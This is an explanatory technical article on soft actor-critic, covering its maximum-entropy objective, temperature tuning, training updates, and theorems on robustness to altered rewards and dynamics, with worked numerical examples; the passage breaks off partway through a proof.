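# Soft actor-critic: maximum-entropy training and the reliability of learned control policies

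## How soft actor-critic trains a control policy

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for controllers that choose continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot or the thrust of an underwater vehicle. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard objective counts only reward, but SAC adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. A coefficient called the temperature sets the weight of this bonus relative to the reward.

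Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced the algorithm at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). They simplified it and automated the choice of temperature in a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), written with co-authors from Google Brain. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues count it among the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

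Researchers disagree about how the randomness in soft actor-critic affects the reliability of the finished controller. Some hold that it makes controllers robust to conditions absent from training, while others think its main benefit is steadier training. A third group reports cases in which it leads a controller to fail, and a fourth argues that safety needs its own objective. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the algorithm optimises and where the randomness enters.

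### A robot that learns to walk

In one task from the second 2018 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, to walk on a flat floor. At each time step, the controller reads the motor angles and the body's roll, pitch, and angular velocities. It then issues an *action*, which here consists of eight numbers, a swing angle and an extension for each leg. A simple lower-level controller turns those numbers into motor positions.

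A single reading is not enough to predict what happens next, because signals arrive late and the feet make and break contact with the ground. The researchers therefore built the *state* from the current and the past five observations and actions. In the theory, a state is a description complete enough that the next state depends only on it and the action taken. Mathematicians call a problem with this property a Markov decision process.

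The *reward* is a number computed at every step. For the Minitaur, it increases with forward speed, measured by a motion-capture system, and decreases with large angular accelerations. The researchers also had to add penalties for large pitch angles and for stretching the front legs under the body, since these were the most common failures that required a person to reset the robot. The algorithm learns to avoid falling only through these reward terms.

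A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions, and a *controller* is a policy in use. SAC's policy is a neural network that maps the state to a mean and a standard deviation for each of the action's eight numbers. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, from which the algorithm draws the action. A *rollout* is one run from a starting state to the end of the episode, and its *return* is the sum of the task rewards collected during the run. The Minitaur's episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and it learned to walk in about 400 episodes, or 160,000 steps, which took roughly two hours.

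The problem is hard because actions have delayed effects. A lunge forward raises the robot's speed now but may topple it half a second later. Reinforcement learning accounts for this with the *Q-value* of an action in a state, which is the immediate reward plus the reward expected afterwards if the policy chooses the remaining actions. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a discount factor, γ. At the usual γ of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) lowered γ to 0.95 for a vehicle that follows underwater pipelines, to shorten the planning horizon relative to a large bonus for completing the route. At that value, a reward loses half its weight after about 14 steps.

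The policy network is called the *actor*. A second neural network, the *critic*, learns to estimate Q-values from recorded experience, and the actor shifts its distribution towards actions with high estimated values. The "actor-critic" in the method's name refers to these two networks, and "soft" refers to the entropy bonus.

### Entropy and the temperature

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the policy's distribution over actions in a state $s$ the definition is

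$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right],$$

the average of minus the log-probability of the action drawn. A choice between two equally likely actions has entropy log 2, or 0.693, and a choice that always falls on the same action has entropy 0. Continuous actions have a probability density in place of a probability, and since a density can exceed 1, the entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$: 0.693 for the whole range from −1 to 1, zero for an interval of width 1, and −2.3 for one of width 0.1. Negative entropy therefore means only that the distribution is narrow on the chosen scale.

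Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. The maximum-entropy objective adds the entropy of the policy at every state it visits:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \,\right].$$

The temperature α converts entropy into units of reward. As α goes to zero the standard objective comes back.

A single decision with two actions, one worth 2 and the other worth 1, shows what α does. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the objective for this one decision is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \alpha\log\pi(a)]$. Define $Z=\sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$ and $p(a)=\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)/Z$. Since $Q(a) = \alpha\log p(a) + \alpha\log Z$, the objective becomes

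$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[Q(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)\right] = \alpha\log Z \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The first term does not depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore $p$ itself, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. For the two actions this gives:

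| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.99995 | 0.0005 |

At α = 10 the policy chooses almost evenly between the two actions and gives up nearly half a unit of reward per decision. At α = 0.1 it picks the worse action about once in 22,000 times. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values divided by α, so actions worth 102 and 101 would produce the same table. If the gap is small relative to α, the choice is almost even, regardless of why the gap is small.

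The entropy bonus affects where the robot goes as well as how much it varies its actions once there. The objective counts entropy at every state the policy visits, so a state where many actions do about equally well is worth more than one where only a single exact action will do, even if the expected rewards are the same. In their first paper, Haarnoja and colleagues describe this as a push towards parts of the state space that lead to high-entropy behaviour. Arguments that maximum-entropy training yields robust controllers, including theorems, start from this objective.

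### Soft policy iteration

Haarnoja and colleagues turned the objective into a procedure by adapting policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

The evaluation half computes the *soft Q-value*: the expected future reward plus the future entropy bonus after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *plain* Q-value is the same quantity without the bonus. The soft value satisfies a consistency condition between one step and the next. Starting from any guess $Q$, one computes a better guess with the soft Bellman backup,

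$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ the soft value of being in it. The entropy of the current state does not appear in $Q(s,a)$, since the action there is already fixed; as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out, it comes in during the improvement step instead.

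Repeating the backup makes every starting guess converge to the same function, the soft Q-value of the policy. If two guesses differ by at most 10 anywhere, they differ by at most 10γ after one backup, which is 9.9 for γ = 0.99, because the rewards and entropy terms are identical in both and cancel. After a thousand backups, the difference is below 0.0005.

The improvement half applies the two-action calculation to every state, with soft Q-values in place of the numbers 2 and 1. The ideal new policy in state $s$ would be

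$$p(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{Z(s)}.$$

With continuous actions nobody can use this distribution directly. It can have any shape the critic gives it, and $Z(s)$ is an integral over all possible actions; for the Minitaur's eight numbers, even a coarse grid of ten values each has a hundred million points. The algorithm therefore restricts itself to a manageable family Π, usually Gaussians, and takes the member closest to the ideal in KL divergence:

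$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}} = \arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(s,\cdot)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}\right).$$

This is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[Q - \alpha\log\pi']$ over the family, by the identity above. $Z(s)$ only adds a constant, so it drops out.

Projecting the ideal distribution onto a Gaussian can lose some of the good actions it contains. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes a policy for putting probability where the ideal has almost none. If a robot could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the ideal distribution has two peaks with a gap between them, and the closest Gaussian will usually cover one peak and miss the other. Haarnoja and colleagues list it as an advantage of the maximum-entropy objective that a policy can keep several near-optimal ways of acting. The ideal distribution does this, but a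 single Gaussian cannot when the alternatives lie far apart. Taricco (2026) notes in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that researchers have turned to more expressive policy classes for this reason.

The first paper proves that repeating exact evaluation and improvement, from any starting policy in Π, converges to a policy $\pi^*$ with $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\ge Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for every policy $\pi$ in Π and every state and action. The new policy does at least as well as the old one in every state, as measured by the old policy's soft Q-values, because the old policy was itself available in Π. Substituting this inequality into the Bellman equation at each successive state shows that the new policy's own soft Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's everywhere. The values therefore never fall from one iteration to the next, and because they are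 bounded above, they converge. At the limit, no policy in Π offers an improvement, and the same substitutions show that none has a higher soft value.

The proof depends on three conditions. First, the set of actions must be finite, so that the entropy bonus is bounded between 0 and the logarithm of the number of actions. The entropy of a Gaussian, by contrast, falls without limit as it narrows. Second, the evaluation must run to convergence. Third, the minimisation must be exact in each state separately. This is possible with a table that has one entry per state, but generally impossible with a neural network, because all states share the same weights and a change made for one state affects others. SAC as engineers run it meets none of these conditions. Haarnoja and colleagues confine the exact form to the tabular case and call the practical algorithm an approximation.

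Later theory has closed part of the gap. *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence with unbounded continuous actions, but it uses a different policy update and leaves approximate versions of that method to future work. For SAC with neural networks, the theorem explains the design, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments. Even when every condition is met, the limit is the best policy in Π for reward plus entropy, and a different policy may have a higher return.

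### One training step

The practical algorithm alternates between the policy evaluation and policy improvement steps of soft policy iteration without running either to convergence. It takes one step in the environment, makes one small adjustment to each network, and repeats.

The actor draws an action from its distribution, and the robot carries it out. The algorithm stores the resulting transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million transitions in the 2018 settings. Each update draws 256 of them at random. With one update per environment step, the algorithm uses each transition about 256 times on average over a long run, so SAC needs less new experience than methods that discard data after use.

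SAC can reuse old data because of how it computes the backup. Given the state and action in a stored transition, the environment determines the reward and next state, whichever policy chose the action. The backup uses the current policy only at the next state, to draw a new action $a'$. Kleuker and colleagues call SAC off-policy for this reason, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another generated. A target that followed the stored actions for several steps would lose this property, since an older policy chose them.

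**Updating the critics.** SAC trains two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each, the target networks $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$. For every stored transition it computes

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min\left(\bar Q_1(s',a'),\,\bar Q_2(s',a')\right) - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right)$$

and nudges both critics towards $y$ by reducing the squared error. If the episode ended with that transition for good, $y$ is just $r$.

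In a made-up example, the reward is 0.5, the two target networks return 10.0 and 9.4 for the new action, the temperature is 0.2, and the log-density of the action is 3. The target uses the lower estimate, so $y = 0.5 + 0.99\,(9.4 - 0.2\times 3)$, or 9.21. The entropy term lowers the target here because a log-density of 3 means that the policy is narrow at that state, and the algorithm penalizes narrow policies.

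Taking the minimum guards against overestimation. Both critics make errors, and an actor trained towards high estimates tends to find actions that a critic overestimates. Two critics with different starting weights rarely overestimate the same action in the same state, so the smaller of their estimates is less likely to be too high. This technique comes from TD3, a rival algorithm from the same year. In their first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC could learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but that two critics made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

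The target $y$ depends on the critics' own estimates, so without the slow copies it would change as quickly as the critics being trained to match it. After each update, SAC moves the copies a small fraction τ towards the current critics: $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\bar\theta$, where θ stands for the critics' weights and $\bar\theta$ for the copies'. With the standard τ of 0.005, the copies take about 138 updates to reflect half of a change in the critics. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, larger values of τ could make training unstable and smaller ones slowed it down.

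**Updating the actor.** The actor should move towards $\exp(Q/\alpha)/Z$, which means lowering the average over stored states of

$$\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \min\left(Q_1(s,a),\,Q_2(s,a)\right),\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot|s).$$

The action is sampled at random, and a random draw cannot be differentiated directly, so SAC uses the reparameterisation trick. It draws a noise vector ε from a fixed standard Gaussian and computes the action as $u = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\varepsilon$, where μ and σ are the outputs of the actor network. For a given ε, the action varies smoothly with the network's weights, so the slope of the critic with respect to the action gives the direction in which to move μ and σ. An older estimator needs only the critic's value, not its slope, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

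The two terms of this loss pull the standard deviation in opposite directions. Suppose that near the best action the critic has the shape of a parabola with curvature $k$, so that a deviation $d$ costs $\tfrac12 k d^2$. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ centred on the peak then loses $\tfrac12 k\sigma^2$ on average, while its entropy grows as $\log\sigma$. Setting the derivative of $\alpha\log\sigma - \tfrac12 k\sigma^2$ to zero gives

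$$\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha/k}.$$

Without the entropy term, the best σ would be zero. With it, the policy is narrow where the critic's peak is sharp and wide where the peak is flat. At α = 0.2, a curvature of 20 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 2,000 gives 0.01. Because this curvature is the critic's, the policy will be too wide wherever the critic has smoothed over a sharp drop in the true values.

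**Squashing.** A Gaussian can produce any number, and motors have limits. SAC therefore passes each component of $u$ through the hyperbolic tangent, $a=\tanh(u)$, which maps the whole number line into the interval from −1 to 1; the software then stretches the result to the range of the actual motor. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this squashed Gaussian the most commonly used action distribution for continuous control. Squashing changes the density, and the algorithm has to correct for it:

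$$\log\pi(a|s) = \log \mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2) - \sum_i \log\left(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\right).$$

With this correction, the entropy in the objective is that of the action the robot executes. Some implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another popular algorithm, instead measure the entropy of the Gaussian before squashing. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) shows that the entropy bonus can then inflate the variance without directly constraining the mean, even when the mean is so far out that every sample ends up at an action limit. In SAC, a distribution concentrated at the limits has low entropy, so the objective penalises it.

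After updating the actor, the algorithm adjusts the temperature and updates the target networks, and then the robot takes its next action. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes the same squashed Gaussian policy, paired critics and slowly updated target networks, so the method has changed little since the second 2018 paper.

The second soft actor-critic paper dropped one component of the first version as unnecessary, a separate network for the soft state value $V(s)$. Haarnoja and colleagues had used a slowly updated copy of this network in the critics' target. They knew the network was redundant in principle, because $V$ can be estimated from the critic and a sampled action, but thought it stabilised training. Kleuker and colleagues have since tested other choices in the critic's design, with about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks. Training the critic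 on differences between actions rather than on full Q-values brought no gain. Targets that look several steps ahead, computed on replayed data without correcting for its age, beat the standard one-step critic on continuous control. That variant also used larger batches and its own update schedule, so the look-ahead may not explain all of the improvement.

### Reward scale and the tuning of the temperature

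In standard reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy. Under the maximum-entropy objective it can, because the rewards grow while the entropy bonus stays the same. The effect is equivalent to cutting α to a tenth, since dividing the whole objective by ten doesn't change which policy is best. Reward scale therefore acts as an inverse temperature. In the two-action example, rewards of 20 and 10 at α = 1 give the better action a probability of 0.99995, exactly as rewards of 2 and 1 do at α = 0.1.

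In the first paper, Haarnoja and colleagues used this equivalence to fix α at 1 and tune the reward scale for each task instead. They chose a scale of 5 for four simulated robots with three to eight action dimensions, 20 for a humanoid with 17, and 10 for another with 21, which correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. On Ant, when rewards were scaled too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward. When rewards were scaled too large, the policy learned quickly at first, but then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution for lack of exploration. Haarnoja and colleagues found no other setting that needed tuning for each task.

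This makes the temperature hard to set by hand. If the reward is based on speed, measuring it in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies the reward by 100, which has the same effect as cutting the temperature a hundredfold. The right value also changes during training, because rewards grow as the policy improves.

The second paper turns the problem around. The user specifies how random the policy should be on average, and the algorithm finds the temperature that achieves it. Formally, Haarnoja and colleagues maximise the expected return alone, subject to a constraint:

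$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right]\ \ge\ \bar{\mathcal{H}}\ \text{ for all } t,$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the *target entropy*. A standard technique for constrained problems attaches a price to the constraint, the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the price at which the constraint just holds. Here the price multiplies the entropy inside the objective, which is the place α occupied before. Haarnoja and colleagues work backwards from the last time step, solving at each one for the policy and its price, and then drop the dependence on time to get a single α. The constraint sets only a lower limit. They expect it to bind nonetheless, because in a fully observed problem the policy with the highest return is deterministic and would have less entropy if it could.

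In practice each training step includes one small move of α to reduce

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\right].$$

The derivative with respect to α is the current average entropy minus the target. If the target is −8 and the policy's average entropy has fallen to −10, the derivative is −2 and α goes up. This gives entropy more weight, so the actor widens its distribution in later updates. If the average is −6, α goes down. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, α will rise to about ten times its former value and restore the old balance. The method is guaranteed to converge for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The second paper's evidence for using the method anyway is that it worked on all the benchmarks tried.

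The user still has to supply the target. The second paper's setting, which has become the usual default, is minus one per action dimension, so −8 for a robot with eight action numbers. To see what that means, take a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in one dimension. Its entropy is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, or $1.419 + \log\sigma$. Setting this equal to −1 gives

$$\sigma = e^{-2.419} \approx 0.089$$

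on a scale from −1 to 1. About 95 per cent of the sampled actions then fall in a band that covers 17 per cent of the range. If the scale stood for a leg swing of 30 degrees to either side, the standard deviation would be 2.7 degrees. A controller trained to the default target is thus mildly noisy, a long way from the "as random as possible" of the usual summaries.

The figure leaves out the squashing by the hyperbolic tangent. Near the middle of the range, the function is almost a straight line, and the standard deviation needed is nearly the same, at 0.090. The function flattens near the limits, so a Gaussian whose centre maps to 0.9 needs a standard deviation of about 0.5 before squashing to have the same entropy afterwards. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes this dependence on the mean. In its reaching task with two action dimensions, where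 the default target is −2, the highest entropy observed was 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.39 for a uniform distribution over the square of possible actions.

The default is a rule of thumb, and recent work departs from it in both directions and for several reasons. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that on a simulated basketball task with 61 joints the default of −61 shrank the variance too fast, and some of its three training runs got stuck at less than half of the average final return; it sets the target to 0. For a drone that searches for gas leaks, *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS* (2026) uses minus one half per dimension and forbids α to fall below a floor. The pipeline-following vehicle has a floor too, at 0.018, with a target of −1.8. *FlashSAC* (2026), a fast variant for robots with many joints, specifies a standard deviation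 and converts it into an entropy, and *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) does something similar on the ground that a standard deviation is easier to interpret. The formula for the unsquashed Gaussian puts the targets on one scale:

| Setting | Target entropy per action dimension | Equivalent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Default of the second 2018 paper | −1 | 0.089 |
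| Gas-searching drone | −0.5 | 0.147 |
| *FastDSAC* | 0 | 0.242 |
| Range tested in *FlashSAC* | −1.58 to 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Automatic tuning therefore replaces a setting that depends on the unit of reward with one that does not. This is an improvement, but the user still has to decide how random the controller should be while it learns.

In the second 2018 paper, the target also applies to the mean entropy over states, although *Mind Your Entropy* describes the mechanism as keeping entropy near the target in all situations. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average because they consider a fixed entropy everywhere a poor solution. They want the policy to explore where the best action is uncertain and be more deterministic where good and bad actions are clearly distinct. A one-dimensional policy meets a target of −1 if its standard deviation is always 0.089, or if it is 0.242 half the time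 and 0.033 the other half. With several action dimensions, the target constrains only the sum of their entropies, so one joint's actions may vary widely while the others' vary little. The states used for the average come from the replay buffer and include many visited by an older, less capable policy. A finished controller's target entropy is therefore a poor guide to how much its actions vary in a particular state, such as at the edge of a staircase.

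### Origins

The idea of maximising entropy alongside reward is older than SAC. Taricco traces it to information theory, to the principle of choosing the least committed distribution that fits the known facts, and to special classes of control problem with tractable solutions. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning in 2008 as a way of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, where many reward functions fit the same evidence. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis developed it into the principle of maximum causal entropy, where "causal" means that the entropy of each action takes into account only what was known when the action was chosen. The thesis also argued that the resulting policies are robust to errors in the model of the environment, an argument both SAC papers cite. SAC's immediate predecessor was soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues published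 in 2017. It estimates the soft Q-values of the optimal policy directly and trains a separate network to draw samples from $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, so its convergence depends on how closely the network's samples match that distribution. SAC instead evaluates its current policy, whatever its form, and improves it from there.

### Three kinds of variation

Words like "stable", "consistent" and "robust" recur throughout the literature on SAC, but they can refer to different things. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) distinguish variability in performance across training runs, over time within a single run, and across rollouts of one fixed policy. Because SAC is designed to train random policies, variation between actions also has to be considered separately.

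Variation *between seeds* arises during training. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run: the initial weights, the noise in the actions, and the order in which data are drawn from the buffer. Two runs with the same code but different seeds produce different controllers, and one may walk while the other falls. In the first SAC paper, "stable" means that runs with different seeds ended with similar returns.

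Variation *between rollouts* is the difference in return when one trained controller, its weights fixed, is run several times. The return varies because of differences in starting position, uneven floors and sensor noise. Chan and colleagues recommend examining the lower tail of these returns as well as their spread, because a controller that typically performs well can still have a few disastrous rollouts.

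Entropy measures variation *between actions in one state*. If the robot is in the same state a thousand times, the policy will draw a thousand slightly different actions. This is the only one of the three kinds of variation that the temperature controls directly, and an operator can remove it after training by using the mean action, as Haarnoja and colleagues did in their evaluations.

None of these amounts can be inferred from another. A training method may produce a deterministic controller on every run, yet one in five of those controllers may be useless. A controller may vary its actions considerably and still get nearly the same return each time, if it varies them only where the choice matters little. If a controller always takes its mean action from a fixed starting state in a noise-free simulator, all its rollouts are identical, but they may all end in a fall. For deployment, reliability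 is the probability that a given controller does its task without unacceptable failure under stated conditions. It is a property of an individual controller and can be observed in its rollouts. Low variation between seeds is indirectly relevant because it makes the next trained controller more likely to resemble those already tested.

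## The view that entropy makes controllers robust

Controllers meet conditions absent from their training, such as a heavier load, a worn motor or an obstacle on the usual path. Many researchers expect maximum-entropy training to prepare a controller for such changes better than training on reward alone. Random actions keep knocking the robot slightly off course during training, so the policy gets practice at recovering. The entropy bonus also favours policies that use several ways of doing the task, so if a change blocks one, another may still work. Haarnoja and colleagues claim without reservation that SAC learns robust policies because it maximises entropy during training.

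SAC's single Gaussian cannot have separate peaks for going left and right of an obstacle from the same state, but the policy can take different routes in different rollouts. Small random deviations early in a rollout lead to different later states, where the mean action is different.

### A forecasting game

Ziebart brought the formal argument to reinforcement learning from statistics, where it is framed as a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each possible outcome. An opponent then chooses the true distribution, which can be any that fits the facts both players know. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs.

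Suppose an opponent picks a coin and a forecaster who knows nothing about it must give the probability of each side. A forecast of 50 per cent for each has a logarithmic loss of log 2, or 0.693, whichever coin the opponent picks. A forecast of 90 per cent for heads has a loss of log 10, or 2.303, if the coin always lands tails. The even forecast has the highest entropy and the smallest worst-case loss. If both players know some averages of the outcome, the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is the highest-entropy distribution that fits those averages. Ziebart extended this reasoning to sequences of decisions.

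The loss in this game measures how well someone predicts behaviour, which suits Ziebart's original problem of inferring a person's goals, but a robot's operator needs a guarantee about reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to provide one in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the reward or the physics to make the policy's return as low as possible. The *robust set* contains the changes the adversary can make. A policy is robust in their sense if its return stays high under the worst change in the set.

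### Altered rewards

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an altered reward $\tilde r$ and takes the temperature as 1. For every policy that gives each action some probability, it equates the worst-case return with the maximum-entropy objective:

$$\min_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right].$$

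The robust set $\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi)$ contains the rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\log\int_{\mathcal A}\exp\left(r(s_t,a')-\tilde r(s_t,a')\right)da'\right]\le\epsilon.$$

Cutting every reward in a state by one unit raises that state's term in the sum by one unit, so ε limits how much the adversary can cut rewards. The expectation is over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make a large change in a few states or small changes in many.

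The proof treats the adversary's choice as an optimisation problem in its own right. Write $\Delta(a)=r(a)-\tilde r(a)$ for the cut to action $a$ in a given state. If the limit ε becomes a penalty with a price of 1, the adversary maximises the average cut minus the penalty, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\log\int\exp\Delta$. This is a concave problem, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\exp\Delta(a)}{\int\exp\Delta(a')\,da'}=\pi(a).$$

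The best cut is therefore $\log\pi(a)$, up to a constant, and the worst-case reward is $r-\log\pi$. Its average under the policy is return plus entropy. Eysenbach and Levine call this result a simple extension of earlier work by Ziebart and others.

In the two-action example, where the rewards are 2 and 1 and α is 1, the policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The worst-case rewards are 2 − log 0.731 and 1 − log 0.269, and both equal 2.313. The adversary has made the two actions equally good, so the policy would gain nothing by changing its probabilities. This value is also the expected reward of 1.731 plus the entropy of 0.582.

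A policy that always takes the first action has a guarantee of only 2. The adversary can leave that action's reward almost unchanged and give the unused action a large reward, which satisfies the constraint without benefiting the policy. Randomness helps in the theorem because an adversary who sees the policy can exploit a fixed choice more easily than a mixed one.

However, the guarantee does not cover the reward the policy was trained on. The policy collects 1.731 under that reward, less than the 2.313 that the theorem guarantees for every reward in the robust set, so the training reward must lie outside the set. The same argument applies whenever the entropy is positive. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method "is *not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on."

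The proof in Appendix A.2 confirms this, with a small correction. Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't change the adversary's best choice, but it changes the value of the problem by ε, which the proof omits. The equality is exact at ε = 0, although the theorem requires a positive ε. For larger sets, the guaranteed value is return plus entropy minus ε. At ε = 0, the example's constraint is $e^{2-\tilde r_1}+e^{1-\tilde r_2}\le 1$. Each term must then be below 1, so the adversary can only choose rewards that are higher than the training reward for both actions.

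### Measuring from a uniform policy

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, object that a useful form of robustness should cover reward decreases too. Their remedy is to replace the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a uniform distribution. With $n$ actions, the two differ only by the constant $\log n$, so the same policy is optimal. The robust set changes, however, because its definition depends on the exact value of the objective. For the two actions at α = 1, the constraint becomes

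$$\tfrac12 e^{2-\tilde r_1}+\tfrac12 e^{1-\tilde r_2}\le 1.$$

The training reward now satisfies the constraint exactly. In the worst case, the first reward falls from 2 to 1.620 and the second rises from 1 to 1.620. Both values are log 2 lower than in the earlier worst case, and they match Theorem 4.1 at ε = 0.693 once the missing ε is restored.

The choice of baseline also settles a disagreement about temperature. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine find that raising α shrinks the set of altered rewards, which they call somewhat surprising. Brekelmans and colleagues find that it grows. The two-action example shows why both results are correct:

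| Temperature α | Expected training reward | Guarantee with entropy | Guarantee with KL divergence | Limit on a cut to the better action (KL form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.525 | 8.444 | 1.512 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.931 | 0.07 |

With entropy, the guaranteed value rises to 8.444 at α = 10, but only rewards far above the training reward can meet it. With KL divergence, a higher temperature covers larger cuts in reward but lowers the guaranteed value. Brekelmans and colleagues observe the same trade-off in a small grid world, where a program earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Strong regularisation protects the program against a strong adversary but lowers the value of the objective.

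Even in the KL form, the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising another's. If a new obstacle makes one action worse and leaves the other alone, the resulting reward lies outside the set, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will do well, though it may. In the example, suppose the first action's reward falls by $c$ while the second stays at 1. The random policy's expected reward is then $1.731-0.731c$, and a policy that always takes the first action gets $2-c$. The random policy does better only if $c$ exceeds 1, when the second action becomes the better one. Keeping an alternative in use raises expected reward when a change reverses the ranking of the actions, and lowers it otherwise.

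### Altered dynamics

For a robot, changes in the physics matter more than changes in the reward. A heavier load or a slippery floor alters the *dynamics*, the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching each next state. Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.2 covers altered dynamics $\tilde p$, but it requires training on a different reward from the one the operator cares about. If $r$ is the operator's reward, which must be positive, and an episode has $T$ steps, the policy has to train on the *pessimistic reward*

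$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t].$$

The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, as in other methods for avoiding risk. The second term is the entropy of the next state, which favours places where the physics is already unpredictable and an adversary therefore has less to exploit. With $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the maximum-entropy objective under dynamics $p$ and reward $r$, the published bound is

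$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ \exp\left(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\right).$$

The set $\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)$ limits the ratio $p/\tilde p$, summed over all actions and next states and averaged along the policy's rollouts. This ratio becomes large when the adversary makes common training transitions rare, so the set tightly limits such changes.

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward, in three steps:

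1. Take the logarithm of the return under the altered dynamics, and rewrite it as an average over rollouts in the training environment. Each rollout then carries a weight, the product of the ratios $\tilde p/p$ along the way.
2. Move the logarithm inside the average. Jensen's inequality, which holds for any concave function, guarantees that this can only lower the value. The product of ratios becomes a sum, so each step contributes an extra term $\log\tilde p-\log p$ that acts like a reward.
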